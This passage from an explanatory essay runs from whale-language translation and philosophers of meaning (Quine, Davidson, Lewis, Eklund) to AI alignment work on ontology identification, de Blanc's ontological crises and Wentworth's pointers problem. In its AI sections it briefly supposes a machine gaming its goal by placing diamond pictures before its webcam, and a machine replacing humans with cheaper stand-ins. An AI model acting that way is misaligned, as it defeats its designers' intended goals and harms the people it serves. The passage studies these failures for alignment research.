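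The other model treats a language as a network of facts, such as which animals eat which. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with Welsh:

| Welsh | English (in a different order) |
|---|---|
| bwytaodd siarc siarc | sharks eat salmon |
| bwytaodd eog bennog | salmon eat herring |
| bwytaodd siarc eog | sharks eat sharks |
| | herring eat mysidacea |

*Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, and the other words follow. In this model the error is at most about

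log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m),

where r and n are the numbers of words in the whale and human languages, d is the average number of facts per word and α now measures how far the two sides agree. More recordings reduce only the second term. If whales and humans agree half as much, each word must appear in four times as many facts to keep the first term the same.

These results concern how much information the texts contain, not how long it would take to find the translator. The simulations of the fact model used ten words and tried every possibility. The results also assume that codas form texts with content to translate. If most codas only identify the caller's clan, the language may be far too simple for the method, however many combinations of clicks it has.

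### When whales have concepts that English lacks

The theory allows for some ontology mismatch. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine that whales measure time in naps, whose length depends on the whale's age. A translator could explain this in the same note before every translation and then write "I just dove for 6 naps". The concept is new to us, but we can define it in English using familiar ones. The note makes the translator's description longer, and the amount of data needed grows in proportion to that length (log |Θ|). If the description becomes too long relative to the number of different texts in the whale language, no amount of recording will be enough.

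Other concepts may have no such definition. The mermaid might be able to translate some remarks only as "(something about echolocation)". The main theorems assume that different whale texts have different translations, but here many different remarks would become the same English phrase. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a version that allows for lost information, in which the translator has to balance that loss against natural English. A translator designed only to sound natural could translate everything as "Hello". They leave the case of partly overlapping languages to future work.

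A mismatch can also make the wrong translator score higher than the right one. The basic theory requires the prior to give every true translation a probability above zero. Language models usually do this, but the true translator must also score higher than its rivals. Suppose whales had one word for anything that returns a strong echo, whether a ship's hull or the air in another whale's lungs. "I swam towards the ship" is more ordinary English than "I swam towards the thing with the strong echo", so the prior would give the wrong translation a higher probability. The fact model allows whales and humans to disagree, but it treats each disagreement as random and independent of the others. A difference in concepts would affect many sentences in the same way, and more recordings might then only make the learner more confident in the wrong translator.

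Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Blegen could check Ventris's readings against pictures of pots. Project CETI may be able to check its translations against the whales' behavior, which it also records, using drones, robotic fish and tags on the animals. Correctly predicting a dive from a translation would be much better evidence that the translation was right than fluent English would be, though it might still be wrong about what the whales take a dive to be.

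## Quine's linguist and whether translation has one right answer

Ventris had only tablets to work from, and sperm whales can't answer questions about what their codas mean. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist who lives among people whose language no outsider has learned, and who will answer her questions for as long as she likes. She has no dictionary, interpreter or related language to help her, and Quine calls this task radical translation. He argues that she could write several translation manuals that contradict one another yet all fit everything her informants say or would say if asked.

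### What the answers can show

A rabbit runs past, somebody says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. She can't test the guess just by listening. If the language has one sentence for "Animal", another for "White" and a third for "Rabbit", people will use each on different occasions, and she will never learn that those who said "Rabbit" would have accepted "Animal" too. So she has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether people agree.

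First the linguist must work out which response means "yes". Gestures could mislead her, since Quine says Turkish ones are nearly the reverse of English ones. Suppose people answer with either "Evet" or "Yok". She can repeat their remarks back to them, and if they usually respond with "Evet", it probably means "yes".

Then she looks for what prompts each answer. Quine defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as a pair of sets:

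(stimulations that would prompt a yes, stimulations that would prompt a no)

A stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eye, or its equivalent for the other senses. Quine uses stimulations rather than actual rabbits because a convincing model of a rabbit would also prompt a yes. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" seem to have the same stimulus meaning, and this is an ordinary hypothesis that further tests could refute. The linguist can identify some logical words in a similar way. A word means "not" if adding it to any short sentence that people accept produces one they reject, and vice versa.

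Her tests can also reveal that people sort the world differently. Quine mentions islanders who are said to call pelicans their half-brothers. They have a short sentence that they accept whenever they see either a half-brother or a pelican, and presumably no equally short one for half-brothers alone. English speakers have a short sentence for half-brothers but none that covers both. This difference shows up in which sentences people accept, so it doesn't depend on how anyone translates them.

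The difficulty starts when the linguist asks what the word "gavagai" applies to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear or a foot still on the animal, and a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of the rabbit's life. Pointing can't distinguish these, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

### One adjustment in full

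It might help to ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Suppose the language has a word "mip", which the linguist takes to mean "is the same as". She points to a rabbit before it runs behind a bush and again when it comes out, and asks whether the first gavagai mip the second. Her informants say yes. So "gavagai" apparently can't mean "rabbit stage", since the stages before and after the bush are different.

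But she has relied on her translation of "mip". If "mip" means "is a stage of the same animal as", then "yes" is also the right answer about stages. Quine describes this adjustment, and the others follow the same pattern. When three rabbits cross a clearing in an hour, people report three gavagai, although far more than three rabbit stages have gone by, so a manual that mentions stages must translate their number words as counting the animals the stages belong to. When a brown rabbit with one white foot appears, people reject "white gavagai", although a white undetached rabbit part is in plain view, so a manual that mentions parts must translate "white" here as "part of a white animal".

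| Native expression | Rabbit manual | Stage manual | Part manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| gavagai | rabbit | rabbit stage | undetached rabbit part |
| mip | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as | is a part of the same animal as |
| three gavagai | three rabbits | rabbit stages from three animals | rabbit parts from three animals |
| white gavagai | white rabbit | stage of a white rabbit | part of a white rabbit |

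All three manuals now predict the same answers. The informants should say "mip" of one rabbit before and after it passes the bush, and of one rabbit's ear and foot, but not of two rabbits side by side. More questions of this kind won't help the linguist choose, because the manuals also translate the questions differently.

Quine never produced two complete rival manuals for a real language. He says that doing so would require translating the whole language a second time, without the usual hints from interpreters. He later found a small example of rival translations in Japanese, which *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) discusses. The Japanese phrase for "five oxen" contains a numeral, a noun and a word called a classifier. On one account, the classifier belongs with the numeral and makes a special form of "five" for counting animals, while the noun means "ox". On the other, the noun is more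 like "cattle", and the classifier works like "head" in "five head of cattle". The whole phrase means "five oxen" on both accounts, and Quine wrote that between them "there is no question of right and wrong".

### Whether the evidence could decide

Quine claims that the evidence never settles which translation manual is right, and also that there is no fact about which one is right. These claims are easy to confuse. There is a fact about what Julius Caesar ate on a particular morning, even if nobody ever learns it. Quine thinks the choice between manuals is different, because it lacks even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

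Some philosophers reject the first claim, arguing that the rival manuals do not fit the evidence. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, cites counterexamples by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor. Evans looked at how words such as "white" combine with "gavagai". The part manual reads "white" as "part of a white animal", which can't be right when people use the same word for a stone. Fodor observed that nothing is both a rabbit and a rabbit's ear. The linguist's informants would therefore reject "some gavagai is an ear", even though an ear on a rabbit is an undetached rabbit part.

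A defender of the part manual can adjust it further. Quine lets a translator translate a word differently in different contexts, so "white" could become "part of a white whole". "Some gavagai is an ear" could become "all the parts of some rabbit are parts of an ear", which is false, as it should be. Williams notes that Crispin Wright and others have suggested repairs. But each repair makes the manual clumsier, and nobody can be sure in advance that the repairs will always work.

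Quine agrees that any sensible linguist would choose the rabbit manual. He says that linguists like to match short words with conspicuous whole objects, but he regards this as a rule of convenience, not a law about how people speak. He may be underrating this rule for human speakers. If infants have to narrow down a word's possible meanings before they hear it, as Wentworth and Lorell infer, then the linguist's preference is a reasonable guess about how her informants learned to talk. She would have less reason to trust it with a speaker whose mind had developed differently.

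### Whether there is a fact to find

The usual objection to the second claim is that Quine lets too little count as a fact about meaning. For him, whether two expressions mean the same thing depends only on people's dispositions to speak. Yoes sets out the complaint that this behaviourism is arbitrary. Scientists accept theoretical terms for things they can't observe directly if the theory explains enough, so why shouldn't a theory of language treat "meaning" the same way?

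Language Log's *Gavagai and TZQQA* quotes Quine's 1987 answer that a psychologist may or may not be a behaviourist, but "in linguistics one has no choice", because each of us learns a language by watching other people speak and letting them correct us. This is a good reason to think that a word's public meaning can't depend on something no learner could detect. It doesn't show that behaviour is all there is to meaning, since what learners bring to learning a language may also matter.

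Quine considered the idea of looking inside a speaker's head. He granted that a bilingual's nervous system may match sentences in the two languages in a particular way. But another bilingual could match them differently and still speak each language just as the first one does. The two would disagree only when they translated, and Quine saw nothing that would make either of them right.

A second objection is that physical theories also go beyond the evidence, yet few people conclude that there are no facts about electrons. Quine discussed physics in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), where he complained that readers had made too much of gavagai. Suppose two theories, A and B, contradict each other but agree about every possible observation, and we adopt A. We then meet foreign physicists whose observations match ours, and we could translate them as believing either A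 or B. Adopting A settles what we think about particles, including those in the physicists' brains, but according to Quine we are still free to translate the physicists either way.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this the argument from above and the one about gavagai the argument from below. The argument from above would have more serious consequences if it succeeded. A farmer who wants to know whether there are rabbits in the field can use any of the three manuals, but translations of a theory could differ about what is true. The argument's weak point is its last step, because someone who thinks that facts about the physicists' brains and training determine what they believe will deny that we are free to choose between translations.

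If there is no fact about whether the linguist's informants refer to rabbits or rabbit stages, then by the same argument there is none about her English-speaking neighbours either. Quine responds that questions about reference make sense only within a language we already take for granted. His late remarks, collected in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation*, show that he wanted to discredit the idea that a meaning is a thing which a sentence and its translation both express, and never meant to prove translators useless.

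### Charity

The linguist also has to decide how often her informants are wrong. The principle of charity is the rule that an interpreter should read speakers as mostly right and reasonable by the interpreter's own standards. Quine, who took the phrase from the philosopher Neil Wilson, defended the rule by arguing that a translator's mistake is more likely than extreme silliness in the speaker. When a friend answers a question with "Yes and no", we suppose that he takes the question in two senses rather than that he believes a contradiction.

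Davidson (1974) gives charity a much larger role in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. His example involves two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails by, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misidentified the boat. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more probably uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. His remark depends on both what he believes about the boat and what he means by "yawl", and you can't work out either without assuming something about the other.

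With an unknown language, the interpreter knows neither what the speaker believes nor what the speaker's words mean. Davidson has the interpreter begin by assuming wide agreement. The interpreter matches each sentence with a condition that the interpreter believes holds whenever the speaker accepts the sentence. The interpreter can then allow for mistakes that are easy to explain, such as those people make in poor light. Davidson says this charity is "not an option", since nobody could start interpreting without it.

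Charity rules out some translations of "gavagai". A manual that combined "rabbit stage" with "is the same as" would make the informants wrong every time they said a rabbit had come back. But charity gives no reason to prefer one of the rabbit, stage and part manuals over the others, because all three make the informants right on exactly the same occasions.

It also makes agreement weak evidence of shared concepts, since the interpreter has been looking for agreement from the start. Quine observes that when other people's minds seem inscrutable, we may simply have translated badly, and when they seem much like our own, we may have read our own habits into their speech more thoroughly.

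### Everything about Karl

David Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974 with a problem that gives the interpreter far more evidence. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) quotes its opening. The problem is to find out what a man named Karl believes, desires and means. We start out knowing none of this, but we know every useful fact about him as a physical system. Lewis asks us to take P, the physical facts about Karl, and "solve for the rest".

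Lewis's interpreter knows what happens in Karl's brain, as well as what he does and says. The interpreter needs constraints to infer Karl's beliefs from these facts. Lewis's version of charity requires the interpreter to attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs a reasonable person would have after a life like his, even if those beliefs are false. Karl's beliefs and desires should also make sense of his actions.

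Lewis refused to accept that two interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions, he wrote, that would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. He made an exception for differences in the grammar behind the sentences, an exception that arguably covers gavagai. Quine could reply that Lewis's position is a declaration of faith, and Lewis did call it his credo.

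In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis offered a further constraint. He held that some properties, which he called natural, mark real similarities between things, while others lump together things that have little in common. Naturalness, he thought, comes in degrees. Take the property of being a rabbit before the year 2100 or a hare after it. Everything Karl has ever called a rabbit has this property, so his past use of the word doesn't rule it out as what he means. On Lewis's view, being a rabbit is the better candidate because it is more natural, and the best interpretation overall is the one that best combines naturalness with fit to Karl's behavior.

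This probably counts against "undetached rabbit part" too, since defining that phrase requires saying what a rabbit is. Whether it counts against "rabbit stage" is less clear. Lewis himself thought of a lasting object as a series of stages, and on that view stages may be at least as natural as rabbits.

Lewis's measure resembles Minsky's preference for simple ideas, but how simple an idea is depends partly on the language used to describe it, whereas Lewis thought that the world determines which properties are natural. If he was right, two very different minds would have the same natural properties available to them. The interpreter would still have to judge which properties are natural. Wentworth and Lorell try to replace that judgement with a mathematical condition in their theorems on natural latents. Even a perfect list of natural properties would help the interpreter more with words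 like "electron" than with words like "polite".

### A network as Karl

Davidson's interpreter, like Quine's linguist, can use only behaviour as evidence. Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, because nobody has the necessary information about a brain. Chalmers points out that we come much closer to having it for an artificial neural network, because researchers can inspect its workings almost completely. He therefore describes a third project, computational interpretation, which starts from the computational facts about a system and any relevant facts about its surroundings, and works out what the system believes and wants.

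He calls the goal propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside, and a propositional attitude is a stance towards one, such as believing or wanting it. Finding concepts inside a network isn't enough. If researchers know only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, they can't tell "kill humans" from "don't kill humans", or a goal from a forecast. Chalmers would like a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes over time, as in this simplified entry from a chess game:

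- Goal: I win this game of chess.
- Judgement (probability 0.8): if I move the queen to f8, I will win.
- Goal: I move the queen to f8.

To interpret an internal state, one can ask what information it carries and how the system uses it. Chalmers illustrates both with a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. They built a probe, a small program that learns to read a fact from a network's internal activity. The probe could tell whether there was a black tile on square e4. When researchers changed the activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. Quine's linguist can't run an equivalent experiment because she can't alter what her informants think they see.

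The experiment shows that the network keeps track of the board, but more than one set of concepts fits the results. The network might represent a tile as "black" or as "belonging to the player whose turn it is", and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied the same kind of network and found that its activity was simpler to read in terms of "mine" and "yours".

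Another case shows how narrow a change to a network can be. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". We would hardly say that a person who gave these answers believed the tower was in Rome, at least not in the usual way.

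Chalmers lists several other problems that access doesn't solve. There is no complete theory of what gives an internal state its content. Theories based on information work fairly well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use handle those better, but often leave more than one interpretation possible, which is the problem Quine raised. Training a probe also requires cases in which people already know the truth. Such cases are easy to find in Othello and much harder to find elsewhere. In ELK, training only on such cases lets two different reporters fit the same data.

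Content may also depend on things outside the system. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could be just like a person here and yet mean something different by "water". If so, even a full record of a network's activity would not determine everything it represents. Finally, a network might have thoughts that none of our sentences can express. Chalmers suggests inventing new notation for these, though it might convey them only imperfectly.

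### Davidson against untranslatable schemes

That last possibility raises the question of whether an entire language could be untranslatable. Philosophers have often supposed that people in distant cultures or periods organise their experience with different "conceptual schemes", so that one group's thoughts have no counterpart in another's. Davidson argues that nobody has given this idea a clear meaning.

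Davidson treats a conceptual scheme as something that languages share if people can translate between them. A wholly different scheme would then need a language that we could not translate at all. It is hard to see how we could know that it was a language, because to regard somebody's noises as speech, we have to credit the person with detailed beliefs and intentions, and we would have to identify these without understanding any of the words.

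Davidson questions whether an intermediary could help. Suppose we can translate the language of Saturn, and Saturnians can translate the language of Pluto, although we can't. How do we know that the Saturnians are translating? If they tell us so, we are relying on our own translation of what they say, and we might reasonably begin to doubt that translation.

Next he considers the view, held by some philosophers, that a scheme organises the world or our experience. But one organises a wardrobe by arranging the things in it, so a language that organised the world would have to distinguish things in the world. We could then compare its groupings with ours, and would be well on the way to translating it.

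Others say that a scheme fits the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory which fits all possible evidence is simply true. An alien scheme would then be one that was largely true but impossible to translate. To see whether this makes sense, he turns to a test that Tarski proposed for theories of truth. For every sentence s of a language, the theory must imply a statement of the form

s is true if and only if p,

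where p is a translation of s into our own language. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concludes that we have no grasp of truth in a foreign language apart from translation, and so no grasp of a language that is true and untranslatable.

Davidson accepts partial failures of translation. One language may have a word for a group of things that another language has no word for, and we can explain the gap using words the two share. But he thinks we have no general principle for deciding whether the other speakers have different concepts or just different beliefs. He also argues that if it makes no sense to say that conceptual schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that everyone shares one.

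We can use Tarski's test to recognise a good theory of truth for a language we can translate, but it doesn't follow that every true sentence can be translated into our language. In the 1980s, the philosopher Thomas Nagel offered a counterexample by imagining people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could have a language and talk about many things, but they would never understand some of the truths we know. If one of them used Davidson's argument to conclude that nobody could have concepts beyond theirs, they would be wrong. We might be in the same position relative to some other beings.

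Davidson's argument is more convincing as a warning about evidence. If nobody can ever translate a whale coda, that will not show that whales have an alien conceptual scheme, because translation would also fail if codas had no content. His argument also leaves room for the kind of ontology mismatch described at the start, between apples and particles, because the person and the machine share a world and each could point out what the other had missed.

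### Languages with other kinds of words

The philosopher Matti Eklund asks in *Alien Structure* (2024) whether there could be languages whose expressions have different kinds of meaning from ours. "Socrates is wise" contains a name, which refers to an object, and a predicate, which attributes a property to it. A language of the kind Eklund considers might have neither names nor predicates.

Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, calls one language alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of expression, or additional ways to combine them, that make a difference to meaning. For example, predicate logic is alien relative to propositional logic because it has names, predicates and words for "every" and "some", while propositional logic can only modify or join whole sentences with words such as "not" and "and". A language is alien without qualification if it is alien relative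 to all familiar languages, and thoroughly alien if it builds its sentences from unfamiliar kinds of expression instead of familiar ones.

Eklund tells a story about an explorer who returns from a planet whose inhabitants have successful science and technology but a language without nouns, verbs or adjectives. She has learned their language, and some of them have learned when to utter our sentences. They don't believe our sentences could be true, because they find it incredible that reality contains objects with properties.

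Such a language is surprisingly hard to describe. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund recalls a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a language has no word for the moon, only a verb meaning "to moon". "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". That is strange, but the language still uses verbs, which are familiar. Another candidate is a "flat" language, in which every word is of the same type. But a sentence such as "Socrates Plato" could just mean that Socrates stands in a certain relation to Plato, which is also familiar.

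Eklund considers what he calls the disguise objection, that any language someone manages to explain in English may only be a familiar one in disguise. If the speaker explains the new sentences in alien terms instead, listeners may doubt that the sentences mean anything. Eklund replies that this makes examples hard to give but does not show that alien languages are impossible.

His positive argument is brief. As Mahant (2025) reports it in *Alien Structure*, a review of the book, it would be a miracle if every possible language were among those we find familiar. That is plausible, but it supports only the possibility of unfamiliar languages. Like Narens's example of a mind that can do sums without the general idea of number, it gives no reason to expect that anyone actually thinks this way.

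Eklund makes the possibility more concrete with his "false theory strategy", which is to take a theory that is false of our languages and imagine a language of which it is true. For example, even if an English name and predicate can refer to the same thing, as "wisdom" and "is wise" perhaps do, there could be a language in which no name and predicate can. Its names and predicates would then stand for different categories of thing from ours. Eklund also retells a story by the linguist Andrew Carstairs-McCarthy, in which a Martian learns that noun phrases refer to things and that adding a verb phrase makes a sentence, which is true or false. The Martian assumes that humans also combine sentences with another kind of unit to make something that relates to the world in a third way, and it is not obvious why human languages don't allow this.

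Mahant argues that if sentences that look very different from English can have familiar meanings, then sentences that look just like English could have alien ones. Speakers on another planet might utter exactly our sentences and mean something with a different structure. The sentences alone would therefore not give an observer enough evidence of what the speakers mean, and Mahant suggests studying their conventions and mental abilities.

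### Borrowing a word from angels

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that human languages can represent anything that any language can. Suppose that angels speak an alien language and use the word "flurg". We can add a word to English with a simple rule:

Let F refer to whatever the angels refer to as "flurg", if it refers to anything.

We often introduce names like this, as when we call whoever robbed a shop "Pete the Robber" before anyone knows who did it. Eklund had anticipated this move, which he calls piggybacking. He replied that F would not represent the thing in the same way as the angels' word does. He thinks one true sentence can show the structure of reality better than another. For example, "There are no dinosaurs" may show it better than "The number of dinosaurs is zero", which suggests that numbers are objects.

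Richardson replies that we can borrow the structure as well as the reference. Nothing about the shape of a symbol determines what structure it displays. Even the letter "A" could stand for "Socrates is wise", if its crossbar stood for Socrates, the rest of the letter for being wise and their connection for his having that property. What matters is a mapping h that preserves how the parts combine:

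h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∘ h(b)

Here ∗ joins the parts of one symbol, and ∘ joins the corresponding parts of the other. For meanings, Richardson adds a second rule, that F should keep whatever feature of the alien word's logical form makes it the better representation. He admits that this is ambitious and may be impossible in practice, but sees no reason it should be impossible in principle. A sceptic could answer that nobody has explained how a rule gives a word a structure that the person stating the rule can't describe.

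Richardson thinks something would be missing even if the borrowing works. He distinguishes indirect understanding, which is knowing that an utterance has a certain meaning, from direct understanding, which is taking in the thought itself on hearing the words, as English speakers do with "the cat is on the mat". We could understand "flurg" indirectly, but understanding it directly may require mental abilities we lack. Richardson therefore redefines an alien language as one that requires, for full direct understanding, cognitive resources that human languages don't use, or familiar ones used in a fundamentally different way. His example is a language that one can follow only by forming mental images. Humans can form such images, but the language would still be alien if understanding English never requires them.

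On this account, as on Eklund's, a language could be deeply unlike ours, but here the difference lies in minds. The account also shows that someone who borrows a word may understand little of what it means. Someone who has only F can repeat what the angels say about flurg, and may even be right every time. But without an angel to ask, that person could not recognise a new case of flurg or work out what follows from its presence.

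## The diamond maker: a goal whose terms the machine's physics may lack

Someone who borrows a word from angels can avoid using it in doubtful cases, but a machine whose goal contains such a word has to act on it. AI theorists study this problem with an imaginary machine that makes as much diamond as it can. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, and the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The machine's score also rises the longer the atoms stay bonded this way.

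The theorists chose diamond because it is much easier to define than happiness or justice. If the machine still goes wrong, the complexity of human values can't be the cause. They also assume the machine has as much computing power as it needs, but Arbital still calls the problem extremely hard.

### How the goal loses its object

Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification* explains the difficulty using AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could predict what its sensors will receive. The best of these programs may model the world atom by atom. But only the program's output, a forecast of the bits from AIXI's webcam, has a known meaning, and there is no general rule for finding diamonds in the rest of the program. If the designers ask for webcam images of diamonds instead, AIXI can put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

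Yudkowsky then imagines designers who know about atoms but not about their parts. They allow the machine to consider only universes made of atoms, and they fix how it represents them. Each atom is an object with a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Now they can write the goal down:

amount of diamond = number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects

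Later the machine sees experimental results that atoms without parts can't explain. A chemist would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and electrons around it, and would go on making diamonds. The machine can't draw that conclusion, because none of its hypotheses contain protons. Its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer, itself made of atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the webcam shows. Real diamonds no longer count, since they consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, so the machine tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. It isn't obvious what it would do as a result.

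Yudkowsky calls the chemist's step "utility rebinding". A utility function scores how good each possible state of the world is, and rebinding attaches the function to a new description of the world. Designers who know quantum mechanics would avoid this particular failure, but there may be something more fundamental than quantum fields. The problem would also probably arise long before the machine made any discovery in physics. A realistic machine would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a goal written for the old representation could fail in the same way.

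Rebinding can also require a judgement about what matters. Once the machine knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Arbital's definition includes it, but designers who had never heard of neutrons would have left the question open. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which is hard because chimpanzees have some parts of a human mind and lack others. The machine could ask its programmers, but if its goal describes them as things made of basic carbon atoms, it may be unable to find any.

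### De Blanc's maps between models

Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had a candidate formula for rebinding, though Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) had proposed a method for very small models. For de Blanc, an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model in which its old goal may not be well defined.

Each of de Blanc's models has a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a table T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He looks for a map φ that translates every state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into several old states with different probabilities. If U is the old goal, the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)), or the average of U weighted by those probabilities when φ gives several old states.

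To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from the old states to the new ones. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) Suppose the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back. This should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect in the new model, and the reverse should hold too. The two models should also agree about the sensors. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the conditions are:

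ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ and φT₁ψ ≈ T₀, for every action

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀

De Blanc calculates each mismatch as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. He then chooses the maps with the smallest total divergence, without using the names of the states.

For example, suppose an oven holds a piece of carbon, which the old model describes as either diamond or graphite. One button switches the carbon between the two, and a second button leaves it as it is. A lamp is lit 90% of the time when the oven holds diamond and 10% of the time when it holds graphite. The new model calls the two states a and b. The buttons work the same way, and the lamp is lit 90% of the time in state a and 10% of the time in state b.

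| Map | a becomes | b becomes | Mismatch with this lamp | Mismatch if the lamp is lit half the time in both states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | diamond | graphite | 0 | 0 |
| Second | graphite | diamond | 10.1 bits | 0 |

Both maps get the buttons right, because swapping two states works the same way whatever their names are. Only the lamp tells them apart. For each state, the second map's error about the lamp adds

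0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 2.54 bits,

and there are two states in each direction, which makes four such errors.

If the lamp is lit half the time in every state, the two maps do equally well. The machine makes diamond if it uses the first map and graphite if it uses the second. If it gives the maps equal weight, it values a and b equally and has no reason to press either button. Watching the lamp for longer won't help. Ventris's grid for Linear B had a similar symmetry until the place names broke it. A scratch test would break the symmetry here, since diamond is much harder than graphite, but only if both models included the test.

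De Blanc tested his method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched ten times from random starting points and found several maps between the old places and the new ones that no small change would improve. The best map matched the left end with the left end and the right end with the right end, and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The agent therefore still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

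De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. The total mismatch depends only on predictions, so a map could blur a distinction that is central to the goal if that distinction hardly affects what happens next.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter kind of translation. It describes each possible course of events by a list of numbers, one for each feature, and requires a linear function Ψ that turns one model's list into the other's without error:

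Ψ(machine's description) = person's description, for every course of events

As with counting the apples in the bag, this is possible only if the machine's model contains the necessary information.

### What human goals point to

De Blanc had both models written out in full, but nobody can do this for a human mind. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth treats a person as an ideal reasoner who chooses actions to maximise

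E[U(X)],

the expected value of U according to the person's own model. X stands for the things the person cares about, such as trees, cars and other people. These are mostly latent variables, and the person cares about their actual values.

Wentworth asks what an AI system should do for somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to that part of the person's model. The pointers problem is to explain what it means for a mind's latent variables to correspond to things in the world, or in another model, and to identify which things, if any, they correspond to. A system that uses the person's model to pursue the person's goal will inherit the person's mistakes, but if it uses a better model of its own, the goal may not apply to anything.

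The system can't always learn what people want from their choices either. Someone may care about strangers whose lives they will never affect, and none of their choices will reveal this. Asking people to rank the system's possible actions can also fail, because an action may not fit into their model of the world. Wentworth's example is asking a premodern thinker about genetic engineering.

He is more optimistic about concepts like "tree". Trees follow a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree helps predict others. Diamonds recur in the same way, so a machine with better physics might well have some way of grouping them. Human goals also involve happiness, fairness and being left alone, and it is less clear that these are patterns an alien would notice.

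### Whether a capable machine would use our concepts

Wentworth's optimism depends on what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are natural, meaning that a wide variety of minds should converge on them.

His main example in *The Plan* (2025) is a gas in a box. Whenever two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their speeds grows. Even a superintelligence would begin with a little uncertainty, and after a short time almost everything it knew about individual molecules would be useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box would remain useful. This follows from the physics of the gas, so it holds for any observer.

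The example is good evidence that any mind that predicts gases well needs this information. But the mind could spread it over a thousand variables and have none for energy alone. Wentworth grants that his mathematical work so far has established much less about how minds represent information than about which information they need. A commenter on *The Plan* doubts that the hypothesis covers "love" or "humor", which may depend on how a particular mind works. Very capable machines may also converge on shared concepts that are different from ours and better.

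Yudkowsky's doubts depend on the kind of concept. In his reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he contrasts electrons with "easy to understand", a concept that depends on a mind's own workings. He also expects less overlap than for electrons when a machine's concepts concern what it can do. He groups human values and corrigibility (roughly, a machine's willingness to let people correct it) with "easy to understand". Much of what people want does concern their own feelings or control over their own future.

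Another participant in the discussion argues that a machine must represent human values to predict human behaviour. For example, knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps in guessing which mistakes students will make. This is a good reason to expect a machine that learns about people to learn something about their values, although, as the participant says, it need not share them. The argument is weaker for a machine with enough computing power to simulate people's particles, since it could predict their behaviour without any concept of what they want.

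If the hypothesis failed completely, Wentworth would consider 99% a reasonable estimate of the chance of disaster. A machine that wanted to keep "humans" alive might replace us with something that fitted its own concept of a human and used fewer resources. But Yudkowsky suspects that they disagree more about whether current training methods can reliably aim a machine at a chosen goal, even one with a fairly short translation into the machine's concepts. He doubts that these methods can, and Wentworth replied that he doesn't rely on them either. So even if both expected to find "diamond" in the machine's model, they would still need a way to make the machine pursue it.

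### Whether a few labelled cases can fix a concept

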